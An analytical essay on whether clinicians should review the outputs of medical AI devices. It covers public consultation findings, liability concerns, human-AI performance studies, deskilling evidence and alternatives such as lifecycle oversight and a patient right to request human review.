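
### What patients expect

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare drew on a public call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses, including 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations (MHRA, 2026). Patients and members of the public said they expected a clinician to check clinical decisions that involve AI. Healthcare professionals warned about over-reliance on AI, and industry respondents supported keeping a human in the loop.

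These people chose to respond, so they may not represent the public. They gave these views in free-text answers, and no multiple-choice question asked whether a clinician should check every output, so the responses can't show how many people want that.

Other research for the Commission involved more representative groups. In December 2025, the Health Foundation surveyed 2,214 UK adults from a randomly recruited Ipsos panel. Respondents found every use of AI in the NHS less acceptable without human oversight, and acceptance fell most for higher-risk clinical uses. In workshops in England and Wales, 75 members of the public heard from experts and discussed real examples. They also wanted human oversight, but supported lighter regulation for lower-risk tools.

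The charity National Voices held workshops with 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. All three groups expected AI to remain under human control and wanted to be able to speak to a person. Carers stressed that AI could miss emotional context. People with a learning disability or complex care needs are probably more likely than most to be atypical patients, so their views are especially relevant, but the groups were small.

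The public clearly wants humans involved, but this doesn't show that human review works. People who ask for a clinician to check outputs presumably expect her to catch mistakes, and they might feel misled if they learned that she had ten seconds to do it.

### Why critics reject the rule

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared to review every output. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says that clinicians often lack time to double-check, tend to defer to a machine that usually does well, and in many cases trained before anyone taught doctors to look for algorithmic errors. A legal duty to review wouldn't by itself give them the knowledge, time, authority and means to intervene that Duke Health lists.

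He also points out that a suitable clinician may not be available. If a tool does an ophthalmologist's job but an ophthalmologist has to check its answers, a clinic without one can't use it. A strict rule could therefore leave some atypical patients with no test at all.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports Price's view that national regulators and hospitals both leave clinicians to catch what they have missed. He cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A clinician who sees one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this. He also notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Without that information, clinicians can't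 easily allow for gaps in the data.

Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. The arrangement depends on clinicians being able to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, likewise describes clinicians as a "final filter" who often know little about how the AI reached its conclusion.

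Hardian Health works for device makers but criticises them on similar grounds. It says that some rely on clinician review to keep a device in a lower risk class, and that they often leave it unclear whether the clinician should trust the output or first make an independent assessment.

These are strong arguments against making the clinician the only safeguard, but removing her makes patients safer only if something else does her job better. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues note that emergency departments often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores, and that much generative AI in primary care is also unregulated. The clinician may be the only person who checks these tools.

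Price wants to keep clinicians involved for now, but he wants hospitals to give them clear and limited tasks, since checking a result for accuracy is a different job from explaining it kindly to a patient. In the long run, he wants devices that work safely with little oversight, and experts who audit random samples of their outputs. But auditing random samples reveals very few errors in rare groups, as the skin-check example showed.

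### Liable for following, liable for overriding

The endocrinologist who judged a flagged thyroid nodule to be benign shows why doctors worry about liability.

| | She follows the flag | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is right | The patient gets early treatment | The cancer grows, and the patient asks why she ignored a warning |
| The flag is wrong | Needless surgery harms the patient, who asks why she ignored her own scan | The patient avoids harm, and the doctor has extra paperwork |

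The clinician could face a claim in two of the four cases, one for trusting the tool and one for distrusting it. She wouldn't necessarily lose either claim, because courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a clinician acted reasonably, not whether she was right. But nobody can yet tell her with much confidence when relying on an AI tool is reasonable.

The UK call for evidence described both mistakes and asked who should be liable. Some respondents chose the clinician, others the hospital or the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability among them. On a separate question, 75% of patient and public respondents said existing liability law was unfit for AI, as did 50% of health professionals, while 62% of industry respondents thought the law had gaps but worked in most cases.

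Fear of liability can distort the doctor's decision even if nobody sues her. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Suppose also that missing a cancer the tool had flagged is 100 times as bad for the doctor as ordering a needless biopsy. Her own threshold is then 1 in 101, or about 1%. If a flagged nodule has a 2% chance of cancer, she protects herself by ordering a biopsy that the patient would be better off without.

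This pressure may be greatest with atypical patients. Guidelines and earlier cases are less likely to cover them, so a doctor who overrides the tool has less to cite in her defence.

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they can't realistically manage. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, was disappointed that the Commission made no specific proposals to update product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection would benefit if more claims went to manufacturers, but manufacturers do have more control than clinicians over who takes part in their tests. If manufacturers were liable for errors in the kinds of patients they hadn't tested a device on, they would have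 a reason to include more of those patients in tests or to exclude them on the label. Excluding them would make the device safer but leave some patients without it.

### Can a reviewer make decisions less accurate?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks included medical diagnosis, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

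The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread (the standard deviation). The last column of the table shows *g* as the chance that a random score from the combination would be better than a random score from the alternative, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Human and AI together, compared with | *g* (95% interval) | Chance that the combination scores higher |
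|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 67% |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 44% |
| The AI alone, when the AI was better | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 35% |
| People alone, when people were better | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 63% |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than people at a task, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. With the birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

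If this is right, review could help atypical patients even when the device is more accurate than clinicians on average. A device that reads typical scans better than a radiologist may read unusual ones worse, and for those patients the radiologist would be in the same position as the people who were good at identifying birds. But the meta-analysis compared different tasks, not different patients within one task, where a radiologist has to work out which scans are unusual.

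The results also varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were students or online workers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers were right.

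Only ten of the papers included feedback on the right answer. When participants received feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the average effect was 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). No experiment tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so something else about the studies could explain the difference.

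This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but clinicians often lack feedback too. A radiologist may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, and few oximeter readings are checked against a blood test. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. Clinicians could plausibly learn a device's common mistakes, especially if hospitals collected outcomes and reported them back. But they will see too few patients with a rare condition to learn much about the device's errors on those patients.

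Research in healthcare looks more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, finds that most of them reported benefits for clinicians who worked with AI. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The results needn't conflict with the meta-analysis, since a clinician working with a device can do better than the clinician alone and still do worse than the device alone.

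Some people already conclude that doctors should step aside. In JAMA in August 2026, a group that included the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that keeping humans in the loop may eventually worsen care, according to EMARKETER. Both Khoslas work in fields that could profit from removing human review. Still, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning, while cautioning that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. When a test uses a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what was unusual.

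### Losing the skill to check

Review also depends on skills that clinicians may lose as they come to rely on devices. In an essay for Time, Doraiswamy and Benioff discuss a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors used AI during colonoscopies to find polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

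Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

This fits with doctors having lost skill or attentiveness, but other changes could explain it. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, since they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 with AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients examined with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Unless the AI made them worse while it was running, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

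If the loss of skill is real, it weakens the case for relying on reviewers, but it is also a problem for autonomous devices that pass uncertain cases to clinicians. Those clinicians would see many unusual scans and few ordinary ones, and might become worse at recognizing what is normal. Asking clinicians to make their own assessment before seeing the output could keep them in practice, though it would take more of their time.

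### Oversight throughout a system's life

In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) proposes spreading oversight across four "loops". In the design loop, clinicians and patients help design the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, changes or overrides its output. In the governance loop, a hospital or other body decides which tools to use and on what evidence. In the learning loop, someone monitors performance and updates after the tool is in use. AMIA considers a clinician's check of the output insufficient because the clinician has limited information during an appointment. It also wants labels that list when a tool should and shouldn't be used, as drug labels do.

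The governance loop helps an atypical patient today if the hospital has already excluded people like her or arranged closer review for them. The learning loop mostly helps later patients, once enough errors have been found. A patient whose condition nobody has anticipated still depends on the clinical loop. AMIA's proposal therefore adds safeguards around clinical review but doesn't replace it.

AMIA says clinicians may not understand these algorithms well enough to oversee them, yet it describes tools as generally lower-risk when their output passes through a clinician. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises the same problem.

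### Testing the clinician and the device together

Price asks how standards could account for differences between the people in the loop, and he wants hospitals to monitor how the human and the AI perform together. A trial could compare the device alone, clinicians alone and the two together, using errors planted in the cases of both typical and atypical patients. This would fill the gap in the earlier experiments with mammograms and X-rays.

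If reviewers catch 50% of the errors in typical patients and 30% in atypical ones, a trial would need roughly 90 readings with planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many clinicians could read the same few cases, so the trial wouldn't need 90 atypical patients. It would need more readings, since clinicians tend to miss errors in the same cases, but this is still far easier than finding thousands of rare patients.

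Such a trial can help a current patient only if the hospital has already run one and acted on the results. If clinicians using the device did no better than the device alone on patients like her, the hospital should arrange another test or a specialist instead of relying on ordinary review.

### Relying on the device

Hardian Health wants manufacturers to collect enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on a device without reviewing its output. Its examples are DERM, from Skin Analytics, and chest X-ray software from Oxipit, a Hardian client. Hardian's business is advising device makers, and autonomy makes their products more valuable because it saves clinicians' time. Price reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, since he wants care to reach places with few specialists.

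An atypical patient in a place without specialists may benefit from the device today, because an imperfect test can be better than none. In a hospital with specialists, she benefits mainly if staff recognise that the device isn't suitable for her. Stronger evidence about the average patient does little to help her if neither the manufacturer nor the staff have recognised that she is atypical.

### A right to ask for a person

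Hospitals could instead let patients choose when a human reviews an output. EU data protection law already contains a limited right of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. It can be unclear whether a medical output counts as such a decision, and the right doesn't apply if a clinician has genuinely made the decision.

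Of the alternatives, letting patients request a review could help an atypical patient the most today, because she can ask for one without waiting for a trial or a new label. She may also know that she is unusual when hospital staff don't. Suppose 10,000 people receive an automated result, 200 of them are atypical, and 30% of those 200 request a review, compared with 5% of the others. Clinicians would then review 550 results, including those of 60 atypical patients. A random sample of 550 would include about 11 atypical patients.

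The advantage disappears if atypical patients are less likely to ask for a review. If only 2% of them asked, clinicians would review 494 results but only four from atypical patients. People can't ask if they don't know that a device made the assessment, and some find it hard to challenge a hospital. National Voices consulted people with a learning disability, who wanted plain-language explanations and described barriers in digital services. Hospitals would therefore have to tell patients clearly when no clinician has checked a result, and accept requests from carers too.

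The reviewer would also need better evidence than the device had, such as a new examination. The right to request a review suits results that can wait, such as those from a skin or eye check. An unconscious patient with sepsis can't request one, and someone with an insulin pump can't request one every five minutes.
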